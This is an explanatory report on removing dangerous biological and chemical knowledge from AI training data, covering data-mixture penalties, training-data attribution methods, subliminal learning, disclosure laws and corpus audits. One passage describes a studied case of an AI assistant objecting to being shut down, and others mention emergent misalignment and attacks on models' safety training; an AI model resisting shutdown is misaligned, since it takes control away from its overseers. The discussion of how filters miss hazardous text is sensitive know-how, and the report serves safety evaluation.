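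If the estimate of hazard is wrong, the algorithm can reduce the penalty without reducing the hazard. Suppose a second classifier checks the documents that the filter kept. Source A has 20 hazardous documents per million, all in technical language, and the classifier finds all 20. Source B has 60 per million, mostly in plain language, and the classifier finds 10. A penalty based on these counts treats B as half as hazardous as A, although B is three times as hazardous, so it pushes the algorithm towards B. This can happen without any deception, because the algorithm is lowering a penalty that leaves out most of the hazardous documents in B.

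The developer could instead base the penalty on how well the small trial models score on WMDP. But a model with 30 or 50 million parameters may know too little to score above chance, whatever mixture it is trained on, so the penalty would barely differ between mixtures. A mixture with less exam-style text could also lower the score by making the model worse at guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found that extra practice on multiple-choice questions raised scores by about two points, which could be enough to distort a comparison between similar mixtures.

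A penalty is most useful alongside a fixed cap, because it discourages the use of hazardous sources even below the cap, and the cap still holds if the penalty fails. Neither protects against a hazardous source that everyone believes is clean.

### Testing again after each change

Repeating the tests of hazardous knowledge whenever the mixture changes would be the most direct safeguard. But tests on small models reveal little about a large one, and a developer can't train a full-sized model for every proposed mixture. In the simulation by Chen, Murray and colleagues, recalculating the whole mixture after each of the five changes took 832 small training runs. Reusing parts of the old mixture cut this to 216 with nearly the same performance. Even the second method would produce too many mixtures to test at full scale.

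A developer could do most of the checking by arithmetic. Once people have estimated the hazardous share of each source from a sample, the developer can recalculate *E* in seconds whenever the weights change. The safety case could then cover the use of a filter with any mixture that keeps *E* below a stated limit, not just the one originally tested. The developer would need a new sample only after adding or rewriting a source, and could save the expensive tests for the final mixture and for changes that bring *E* close to the limit.

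This also works for programs written by agents, but a person can't tell the result just by reading the program. The best programs in *AutoData* are less than twenty lines long in outline, yet they choose documents by combining scores for length, variety and predictability. The developer would have to run the program, count how many documents it chose from each source, and put those counts into the formula. The hazardous share could also be higher among the chosen documents than in the source as a whole, so people would need to check a sample of the chosen documents.

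When a method changes the mixture during training, the developer cannot calculate in advance how many times the model will read hazardous documents. The training system would have to count the documents it draws from each source, including repeats, and stop the run if the expected number of hazardous readings so far exceeded the limit.

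## Can dangerous knowledge be traced back to the data it came from?

Researchers use training-data attribution to estimate which training examples were responsible for something a model did, such as answering a question about a pathogen. Counting the hazardous documents in the training data doesn't show which of them, if any, taught the model something. A developer could use attribution to find the document behind a dangerous answer and learn how it got past the filter.

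The ideal test is to train the model with a document, train it again without the document, and compare the two. If *f* is the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability the model gives to the correct answer, the effect of document *z* is

*f*(trained with *z*) − *f*(trained without *z*)

averaged over several runs, because training involves chance. Testing every document this way would take one extra training run per document, or 410 million runs for the pretraining corpus of O'Brien and colleagues.

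Even retraining the model without a document to measure that document's effect can mislead. If a fact appears in ten documents and the model needs only five of them to learn it, removing any one changes nothing, so each document scores zero although together they taught the fact. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging a document's effect over every possible subset of the others, but computing it for a corpus of just 20 documents would take about a million training runs. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi et al., 2026), which describes an open-source attribution library, explains that practical methods instead estimate the effect of leaving out one example and assume that these effects roughly add up.

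### The influence function

The best-known estimate is the influence function, which comes from statistics. It approximates how *f* would change if the document counted slightly more in training:

Influence(*z*) = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ **H**⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

Here *θ* is the model's trained weights. The last term, ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*), is the gradient of the loss on document *z*, the direction of weight change that would worsen the model's predictions of that document fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way, which is why the formula has a minus sign. The first term, ∇*f*(*θ*), is how much the answer's log-probability changes with each weight. The influence is positive if learning the document moves the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more likely.

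The middle term, **H**⁻¹, corrects for the rest of the corpus. It is the inverse of the Hessian, **H**, which measures how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights move. In directions where the loss curves steeply, the other documents constrain the weights, so one more document barely shifts them. Where it is nearly flat, the same document shifts them further.

**H** has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 6.9 billion weights it has about 48 billion billion entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Older methods approach the answer in small steps without writing **H** out, but they can need thousands of steps, each of which takes at least as much computation as a gradient. A developer can do this calculation once per question and reuse the result for every document. The method still needs a gradient for each document, which means processing the whole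 corpus again.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to apply influence functions to large language models. They studied models with up to 52 billion parameters, whereas the largest earlier application was to image models with 300 million. Their method, EK-FAC, approximates each layer's curvature matrix separately, using two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. It was about as accurate as the older step-by-step method and far faster.

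One of the study's test cases was a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For the smallest model, with 810 million parameters, the training texts that most influenced the reply only shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing". One was about Anglican churches after the American Revolution. For the largest model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely spaceship computer asks its crew why they must leave.

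Influence was also spread across many sequences. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. An influence of 1 would mean that adding another copy of a sequence multiplies the answer's probability by about 2.7. In plots of the highest scores for eight questions, none reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1. The model seemed to have learned these answers from many texts. A rare laboratory fact might depend on fewer, but the result is a reason not to expect a single source.

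The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, but developers stop well before that. Grosse and colleagues therefore checked their estimates against a modified target that keeps the weights near their final values, but they did not settle how well that target reflects real training. They could search only part of the corpus, and they ignored all weights outside one type of layer.

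### Cheaper methods

A simpler approach drops the curvature term and compares gradients directly. A document scores high if it and the answer push the weights in similar directions. Each gradient is as long as the model's list of weights, so researchers compress it by multiplying it by a random matrix, which roughly preserves the similarity between gradients. *TRAK* (2023) used this technique and tested whether it could identify which of a set of short texts had taught a model a new fact.

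Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, extended the approach to a full pretraining corpus. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers, approximately corrects for curvature, and scales all gradients to the same length so that long documents do not dominate. They searched all 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) used to train an 8-billion-parameter model. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes. At the same rate, the 17 trillion tokens that Sirovatka and colleagues used for their largest model would take about 9,200 terabytes.

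Methods that work on small collections can fail at this scale. Chang and colleagues got reasonable results from TRAK when it had to pick the right sentence from a few hundred, but it almost never found a right one among 19.6 million.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, work back from a model's answer to its training data. They train one copy of the model slightly towards the answer and another slightly away from it, then see which training examples the copies predict better or worse.

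Text matching needs no gradients. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the entire training data of the Allen Institute's OLMo models for exact copies of phrases in an answer. For the largest model, this is 4.6 trillion tokens from 3.2 billion documents. The search takes about 4.5 seconds per answer on a machine without AI chips because the tool uses an index that sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document didn't necessarily cause the answer and may not support it.

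### Which document states the fact, and which changed the answer?

A developer who asks where a model learned something may be looking for documents that support the model's answer or for documents that shaped the model's behaviour. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) calls the first search corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution.

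Chang and colleagues tested their method on 5,415 ordinary facts, such as the country where a college is located. They compared it with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, and with Gecko, which compares meanings. For each fact, they checked whether any of the ten highest-ranked passages stated it. They also gave the model one more training step on each passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

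| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko (similar meaning) | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| Gradient similarity, unscaled | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| Gradient similarity, scaled to equal length | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Word search was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the answer about 2.5 times as much. Many of TrackStar's passages supported a guess rather than stating the fact. When the model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu. For a poet's native language, one passage said that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a sensible guess. Some results were noise, such as a page about a comics podcast that was the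 top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded.

However, the extra training step is an imperfect measure for a safety case. If the model learned a fact from a document early in training, that document may add little at the end, so it would score low despite being the true source. Matlin and colleagues make the general point that a document's past contribution and its future value need separate evidence. A developer investigating a failed filter mainly needs evidence of past contribution.

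The passages that influence a model's answer and the passages that state the fact seem to overlap more as models improve. TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often when the model was larger or had trained for longer. If this continues, attribution may become easier to interpret for the most capable models, though a large gap between the two sets of passages remained at 8 billion parameters.

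### Checking the estimates by retraining

Quirke and colleagues tested four attribution methods on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on encyclopedia text. They retrained the model 400 times on different selections of the data and compared the measured changes with the changes predicted from the attribution scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that a method ranked the outcomes perfectly.

| Method | How it works | Correlation with retraining |
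|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Works backwards through every training step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Uses a few saved stages of training | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Uses the final model and approximate curvature | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Uses the final model and compressed gradients | 0.184 |

The method that scaled to a full pretraining corpus was the least accurate, and the nearly perfect one requires reconstructing the whole training run. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attributed this to the approximate curvature, uncertainty about whether training had converged, and the fact that changing a model's weights doesn't necessarily change its behaviour.

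A weak correlation can still help pick out extreme cases. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, scored 939,343 fine-tuning examples by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe answers, which took about an hour on eight H100 chips. They removed the highest-scoring 20% and trained models on the rest. This cut the success rate of an automated attack on the models' safety training by up to 22%, more than filtering with a language model as judge did. Many of the removed examples looked harmless, such as arithmetic told as a story or records of a software tool failing.

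Removing whole documents can be too crude. Matlin and colleagues discuss an experiment by Coalson and colleagues (2025), who traced toxic language in a 160-million-parameter model. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The scores had failed to separate toxic passages from common words and odd tokens in harmless ones. After correcting for this, the researchers suppressed about 2% of tokens during training and reduced toxicity by a factor of four to ten.

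Both studies concern propensities, which have many sources. They also leave open whether attribution is worth the resources it takes when a classifier is available. Quirke and colleagues report that, for one kind of misbehaviour, removing examples chosen by attribution worked as well as using a leading harmful-content classifier, and sometimes better. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, found that attribution did better than the same classifier in one of its settings. Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should have to beat methods that need fewer resources when both are given the same total, including what is spent on the search.

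### Why finding nothing proves little

If attribution leads to a page describing a dangerous procedure, anyone can read the page and confirm that the filter missed it, so the premise that such material was removed is wrong for at least that page. Failing to find such a page is much weaker evidence that the premise is true.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that some document in the corpus states a certain fact. If TrackStar had a 51.5% chance of finding such a document, an unsuccessful search would lower the estimate only to about 33%. With BM25's 84.5%, it would fall to about 13%. These chances are rough. Some of the facts Chang and colleagues used may not have appeared in the corpus at all, so the methods may find existing sources more often than this. But they may do worse on documents that slipped past a hazard filter, because those documents are unusual. If a blocklist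 missed a protocol because its author used plain words, a word search for the technical terms will probably miss it too.

Attribution also works poorly when a model's accuracy is near chance, as Matlin and colleagues note, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored near chance on the cloze version of WMDP. Researchers can still look for the documents that push a model towards the correct answer, even if it gives a wrong one. But the method always ranks some document first, so a person has to judge whether the top results are real sources or more irrelevant podcast pages.

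If a model reliably knows a hazardous fact that has no source in its training corpus, that still undermines the inability argument. The model must have worked the fact out, which contradicts the premise that it cannot reconstruct missing knowledge, or received it in some other way. Searching the corpus for the source of a dangerous answer can therefore help identify which premise failed, but it cannot show that the model is ignorant, whether or not it finds a source.

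Outsiders usually cannot run the search. EK-FAC and TrackStar need the training data as well as the final weights. MAGIC and SOURCE also need checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), which developers of open-weight models seldom publish. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) had to search an openly available corpus instead of the models' actual training data. Its results identify the kind of text that may have shaped the models, but do not show that the models were trained on those documents.

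### Using attribution to repair a filter

Attribution is more useful for improving a filter than for certifying one. Suppose a filtered model correctly answers a question about growing a dangerous virus. The developer could proceed as follows:

1. *Rule out a lucky guess.* Ask the question in several wordings and without answer options.
2. *Search for both kinds of source.* Use word search and a gradient method on all the training data, including the fine-tuning examples, and have a specialist read the best candidates from each.
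3. *Find out why the filter kept them.* Suppose three candidates are lecture transcripts that explain the procedure in everyday language, with too few blocked terms to reach the classifier.
4. *Repair the rule.* Deleting three transcripts would leave any similar ones in the corpus. The developer could add plain-language examples to the classifier's training set, send more documents to it, run the new filter on everything, and check a sample of what it removes.
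5. *Retrain a small model.* Train one version on data from the old filter, one on data from the repaired filter, and one on the old data minus an equal amount of randomly chosen text.

The random removal in the last step shows whether the repair did more than shrink the corpus. Each version needs several training runs, because variation between runs could hide a small effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used 12 runs per dataset, combining four random starting points with three orders of the data.

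A small model might never learn such a rare fact from either corpus, so the developer could instead take a small model trained on the filtered corpus and fine-tune it on text in which the suspect documents make up a much larger share. This would test whether those documents can teach the fact, but not whether the large model learned it from them.

Quirke and colleagues have tried something close to this. They fine-tuned one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from WMDP's hazardous material. They used MAGIC to score how much each token helped with WMDP's biology questions, then retrained without the highest-scoring 10%. Loss on the questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing a random 10%, so MAGIC had clearly found text that mattered for answering them. But most of the text was hazardous to begin with, so the experiment didn't test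 whether the method could find three transcripts among hundreds of millions of harmless documents.

Matlin and colleagues point out that a change to the data can help without proving that the explanation behind it was right or that the change will work elsewhere. They also warn that maps linking skills to their sources in the data could help someone concentrate harmful abilities in a model. The developer's list of candidate documents would be a short collection of the most useful hazardous documents in the corpus, so it would need protecting.

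### When a model wrote the source

Synthetic data makes knowledge harder to trace to its source. Text matching fails first, because a rewritten document no longer shares long phrases with its original. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that even a small change, renaming the variables in code, weakened text matching. OLMoTrace, a text-matching tool, did well on snippets of 7 tokens but fell far behind a method designed for the task on snippets longer than 15 tokens, because each new name interrupted the match.

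Gradient methods can still find a rewritten document, since they don't need identical wording. But if a developer has expanded one passage into 100 versions, each may contribute so little that none ranks highly. When the search does find a version, the developer may not be able to trace the knowledge past the model that wrote it, because they may not have that model's training data. If a student model learned from a teacher model's probabilities instead of its text, the developer has nothing to search unless they saved those probabilities.

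The hardest case is a trait that passes from a teacher model to a pupil through unrelated text, such as a preference for cats carried by number sequences. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested whether attribution could find the sequences responsible. They used three models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and tested three animals with each model. For every combination, they ranked the teacher's output by influence, then trained one pupil on the top tenth and another on the bottom tenth.

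EK-FAC worked best when it scored individual tokens, and the highest-scoring tenth always transmitted more of the preference than the lowest-scoring tenth. The gap ranged from a quarter of the training data's full effect to slightly more than the full effect. When the researchers ranked whole sequences instead, EK-FAC gave no detectable separation for three of the nine pairs. Simpler gradient comparisons had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings. In one model, the method worked well for dogs and poorly for elephants, and the researchers could not explain why. They also knew which animal to look for, which an auditor might not know.

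Records of which model wrote each example can make up for some of this. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compared a model's internal activity, not its gradients, to trace a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 to its preference data, the pairs of better and worse answers used late in training. Removing the examples it identified reduced the behaviour by 63%, and removing everything from the models that had produced the problematic examples reduced it by 85%. These tests were possible because OLMo's developers publish their late-stage training data and checkpoints. The researchers say that testing other models this way will have to wait until more developers do the same.

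## What do training-data disclosure laws certify?

Outsiders can trace what the OLMo models learned because the Allen Institute publishes their training data. Most developers publish far less, but laws in the European Union and California now require them to describe their data, and a Chinese standard limits how much harmful content the data may contain. A detailed description, verified by someone other than the developer, could support the inventory premise, that the developer knows everything the model was trained on. But legislators wrote most of these rules with copyright and privacy in mind, and none requires a developer to report how much dangerous biology its training data contains.

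### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, and other companies build them into their products. Providers fill in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025 and applies to open-weight models too, but providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before it took effect.

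The form covers every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning, so in principle it covers all the training data. It leaves out documents that a model retrieves while in use, unless the model learns from them.

The provider can leave many sources unnamed. It must name a public dataset only if the dataset makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images. If a developer's public text datasets totalled 10 trillion tokens, it could leave one of nearly 300 billion tokens unnamed, which is more than half the size of the pretraining corpus O'Brien and colleagues used. For licensed data, the provider states only that it has licences and which types of data they cover. It must name other private datasets only if they are publicly known.

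Providers report the total amount of text as one of three ranges, the highest of which starts at 10 trillion tokens. They don't have to disclose the data mixture, which the Commission left out to protect trade secrets. Without it, an evaluator can't work out how often a model was trained on documents from a source rich in hazardous material.

The rules on synthetic data are more useful. A provider must name any general-purpose model on the market that generated training data for its own model, and link to the generating model's summary if there is one. A reader could follow these links from model to model, as a lineage record would require. But if the provider used a model that it never released, a general description is enough. The form also leaves out AI models that clean or enrich data, so a provider need not reveal that it used a language model to decide which documents were hazardous.

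The only part of the form that deals with harmful material covers illegal content. Providers describe in general terms what they did to avoid or remove it. The Commission mentions child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of protected works. Virology papers are legal, so a developer could leave all of them in its corpus and still complete this part truthfully.

Terrorist content is the category closest to dangerous knowledge. Since 2021, EU rules on online content have treated instructions for making weapons or hazardous substances as terrorist content if they are meant to help someone commit a terrorist offence. Those rules exempt research and educational material, which makes up most of what a filter for dangerous biology has to find.

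The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether the provider trained on a particular work. A summary that passes has therefore been checked for completeness but not compared with the training corpus.

### What regulators can see in confidence

Article 53(1)(a) comes nearer to what a safety case needs. Providers must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request. INNOQ's *Article 53*, part of an online guide to the Act, explains that Annex XI sets out what this documentation must contain, while Annex XII covers a separate set for companies that build on the model. Under Annex XI, providers must report where the data came from, how they selected, cleaned and filtered them, and how they looked for unsuitable sources.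 A regulator could use this to ask which filter a developer ran and on what. But the annex doesn't define "unsuitable" or require an estimate of what the filter missed.

The European Commission's official text of *Article 53* exempts models released under free and open-source licences from the documentation duties, unless they pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most advanced models. A developer of a smaller open-weight model can therefore avoid the one rule that covers filtering methods, even though filtering matters most for models whose copies nobody can monitor.

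Companies can voluntarily use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its documentation form has entries for synthetic data, filtering methods, and measures against unsuitable sources, such as those containing illegal content or personal data. The Code's safety chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, lists filtering and cleaning training data as a measure companies might take, but sets no standard for how well a filter should work.

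The EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to address the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But a provider can do this by monitoring users or teaching the model to refuse, without filtering any training data.

### What changed when enforcement began

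In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that an exhaustive search for published summaries had found four, none of them from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They also assessed a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. Its answer to a question about whether Microsoft had used public data was that the company follows the laws on personal information.

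The Commission could not punish anyone until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand documents, order corrections and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models and restrict access to them, as Stan (2026) describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Many more summaries appeared around that date. The AI Accountability Lab, a Dublin research group to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong, had found 39 by 7 August, according to its post *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* counted 80, along with 46 models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, that the lab thought should have a summary but did not. The lab's lists included no Kimi model from Moonshot.

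The AI Office made its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries. Another covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. Mondaq's account of the second set doesn't mention training data, so there is no public sign that the regulator has examined any company's CBRN filter.

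Outsiders have few formal ways to challenge a summary. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the public complaints tool excludes the duties in Articles 53 to 55. Companies that build on a model have their own channel, and employees or contractors can report anonymously. A biosecurity researcher who doubted a developer's account of its data filtering would have no dedicated channel.

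### Reading one summary closely

OpenAI published its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) when it released the model in September. It chose the highest size band for text and described the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". It named one public dataset, Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, but not the versions it had used. The template requires providers to name the main websites their crawlers visited, but OpenAI instead listed kinds of website, including academic, research and patent repositories.

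A corpus with research and patent repositories almost certainly includes a great deal of biology and chemistry. Because OpenAI did not avoid the sources where dangerous knowledge appears, a claim that Astra lacked such knowledge would have to rest on the filter.

According to the entry on synthetic data, OpenAI used its own models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, to write some of the data. GPT-5.4 scored high on WMDP's biology questions, so OpenAI could not argue that the models that wrote Astra's data were ignorant of the subject. It would have to show that their text didn't pass the knowledge on to Astra, and the summary contains no information about that.

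An evaluator can make only a rough calculation from the size band. At about 1,200 tokens per document, roughly the average in the pretraining corpus of O'Brien and colleagues, 10 trillion tokens is more than 8 billion documents. If 1 in 10,000 were hazardous before filtering and the filter caught 95% of them, about 40,000 hazardous documents would remain. The summary gives neither the hazardous share nor the filter's recall, so the evaluator has to guess both.

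An evaluator also can't tell from the summary whether "safety" filtering covered weapons. Astra may well have had a CBRN filter, since OpenAI described one for gpt-oss. Its absence from the summary isn't evidence against it, because the form has no entry for such a filter apart from optional comment boxes. Under illegal content, OpenAI wrote that its measures "may include" keyword rules and classifiers, which doesn't commit it to having used either.

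Private data are harder still to assess. OpenAI wrote that it had worked with third parties to obtain data from "a diverse set of domains and contexts". Its summary for GPT-5.5 has the same sentence with a different model name. If the company had bought a large collection of virology papers between the two releases, the entry could have been worded the same way.

The summary also covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". Under the Commission's notice, a provider that keeps training a model has to update its summary every six months, or sooner if the changes are significant. Until it does, an evaluator can't see whether later training has restored removed knowledge, so the summary gives little support to the persistence premise.

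Astra's summary is not unusually vague. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) identifies the models that wrote synthetic data only by type, such as "large language models". It describes the measures against illegal content as "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Anthropic's researchers had published a detailed experiment on CBRN filtering a year earlier, but readers can't tell from the summary whether the company used such filtering for this model.

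The AI Accountability Lab gave Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's a C and a D+. The highest grades went mainly to smaller, more open projects, such as the Swiss model Apertus, which received an A and an A+. The lab scores optional entries as if they were required, so a low grade doesn't prove that a provider broke the law. A high grade isn't evidence that a model is safe, either. The image company Bria received an A for usefulness for a summary that reports training only on licensed data, and the template requires very little detail about such data.

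### California and China

California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The summary must cover twelve items, including who owns the data, whether the data include copyrighted or personal information, how the developer cleaned or processed them, and whether it used synthetic data. A developer could describe a CBRN filter under cleaning and processing, but the law doesn't mention hazardous content. It also doesn't name an agency to verify the summaries.

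PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic described their training data broadly and withheld details of particular datasets. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes the company's systems together, as trained on trillions of tokens of public, partner, user and synthetic data.

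xAI sued California at the end of 2025, arguing that the law would force it to give up trade secrets and would compel speech in violation of the US Constitution. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI has since published summaries of some Grok models under the EU rules. Disclosures as general as these probably reveal few secrets, which weakens the complaint about trade secrets but also shows how little the public learns.

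China, by contrast, sets numerical limits on the content of training data. Its cybersecurity standards committee issued basic security requirements for generative AI services in 2024, and a national version followed in 2025. Under the 2024 text, a developer may not train on a source if more than 5% of the material sampled from it is illegal or harmful. Before launching a service, the developer must also have people inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must pass. Most of the listed risks concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights.

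Having people check a random sample is closer to an audit than anything in the EU or Californian rules, but the sample size and pass rate are suited to catching common problems. Up to 160 of the 4,000 items could fail without breaching the 96% rule. If 1 document in 10,000 were a hazardous biology text, the sample would contain 0.4 of them on average, and there would be a 67% chance that it contained none. A corpus with hundreds of thousands of such documents could easily pass.

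| Rule | Who sees the information | How detailed | Synthetic data | Hazardous content | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Anyone | Size bands, large public datasets, main websites; no mixture | Declared, with the names of models on the market | Illegal content only | AI Office checks the form |
| EU technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Provenance, selection and filtering methods | Has an entry in the Code of Practice's form | "Unsuitable" sources, without a definition | AI Office can demand and examine it |
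| Safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice | AI Office | Risks and safety measures for the most advanced models | No specific entry | CBRN risk, with filtering as one possible measure | AI Office, with outside evaluators testing the model |
| California's AB 2013 | Anyone | High-level summary under twelve headings | Declared | Not covered | No named agency |
| Chinese security standard (2024 text) | Regulators, when a provider registers a service | Pass rates on samples | No separate rule | Illegal and harmful content, mostly not about weapons | The provider or an assessor it hires |

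### Why rules for copyright don't fit

The Commission's notice lists copyright holders first among the beneficiaries, then people whose personal data developers collect. It also mentions researchers, who might study the harms associated with the data, but the form gives them little useful information. A list of the largest sources helps an author who suspects infringement, because one match is enough to show that a particular book is in the corpus. Someone assessing an inability argument has to establish that a certain kind of material is absent, and a few documents in a minor source could refute the argument.

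The UK's Information Commissioner's Office spent two years examining developers of leading models. National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model* reports that many did not sufficiently understand whether their training data contained personal data. Personal data are far more common on the web than weapons-related biology, and for years companies have had legal reasons to look for them. A developer may have searched harder for material on pathogens than for names and addresses, but the finding is a reason not to assume that developers know what their training data contain.

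### How much more should developers disclose?

In the first months of the EU disclosure duty, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* objected that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published only brief descriptions, far short of the template. Maynard, who compiled the published summaries into a dataset, thinks the template's design limits what any summary can reveal. Better compliance would give safety evaluators more names of websites and datasets, but the template would still have no entry for what a filter targeted, the share of text it removed or its recall.

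Some additional disclosures would be useful and carry little risk. If OpenAI named the versions of Common Crawl it used, biosecurity researchers could download the same pages and estimate how many were hazardous before filtering. This wouldn't help anyone find the hazardous pages, because the archive is public and contains billions of pages on many subjects.

Publishing other details could do harm. A table of how many documents a CBRN filter removed from each website would help an evaluator judge the filter, but it would also rank websites by how much dangerous material they hold. A developer could give it to the AI Office in confidence. The Commission can already request documents that show compliance with Articles 53 and 55, so it could request the table without a new law, at least for models that the open-source exemption doesn't cover. Whether its staff could then judge the table depends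 on technical methods for checking a corpus.

### Restricting the most dangerous data

Disclosure doesn't stop a misuser from obtaining dangerous data. O'Brien and colleagues regard the scarcity of that data as the main obstacle to undoing their filter. Some researchers therefore want to control the data at its source.

In February 2026, a group of biosecurity researchers proposed in the journal *Science* that governments sort biological data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels", modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most data would stay open. The strictest controls would apply to a small amount of data, such as measurements that link changes in a virus's genes to how easily it spreads. Approved researchers would work with this data in secure computing environments. Similarly, scientists already have to apply for access to some human genetics databases, to protect donors' privacy.

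These controls would suit experimental results, the kind of knowledge that filtering protects best. Keeping the measurements out of circulation supports both the reconstruction premise and the persistence premise. The controls could also make it easier to verify that a developer's corpus lacks the data. If a database logs everyone who obtains its contents, a regulator can see from the log that the developer never did, and doesn't have to search the corpus.

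Opponents can reply that the same measurements help scientists design vaccines and monitor outbreaks, and that an approval process would slow this work, especially at poorer institutions. The controls would also have to be international, since a laboratory in a country without them could publish similar results. One leaked copy would defeat the controls, and they would do little about data already public, such as the viral sequences that researchers used to restore the filtered protein models.

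## Can an auditor check a corpus that no person can read?

A regulator who obtained a developer's whole corpus would have too much text to read. An auditor can instead read a random sample, plant known documents to test the filter, or check records that tie the corpus to the finished model. An auditor who has only the model can test whether it seems to have been trained on a particular text.

### Reading a random sample

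If a share *p* of the documents is hazardous, the chance that *n* randomly chosen documents include none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. So an auditor who reads *n* documents and finds nothing hazardous can say with 95% confidence that the true share is below about 3/*n*. For a corpus of a billion documents, and at one minute of reading per document, this gives:

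| Documents read, none hazardous | Reading time for one person | Highest plausible share | Hazardous documents that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 3 months | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 2.5 years | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 25 years | 1 in a million | 1,000 |

In the earlier examples, 1 document in 10,000 was hazardous before filtering. A clean sample of 30,000 would therefore show little more than that the filter had removed something. If the auditor finds one hazardous document, the upper limit rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

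The samples that developers read to judge quality can be much smaller. *1.5-Pints Technical Report* (2024) describes two people who compared datasets by reading 385 examples. A sample of that size is enough to estimate a common property, such as the share of badly written pages, to within five percentage points. But even if all 385 documents were clean, a corpus of a billion could still contain nearly 8 million hazardous ones.

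These limits assume that the reader recognises every hazardous document. If she recognises only a share *s*, the limit becomes 3/(*ns*). With *s* at 80%, the limit from a clean sample of 30,000 rises from 100,000 hazardous documents to 125,000. If she always misses one kind of document, such as protocols in a language she can't read, a clean sample of any size gives no limit for that kind.

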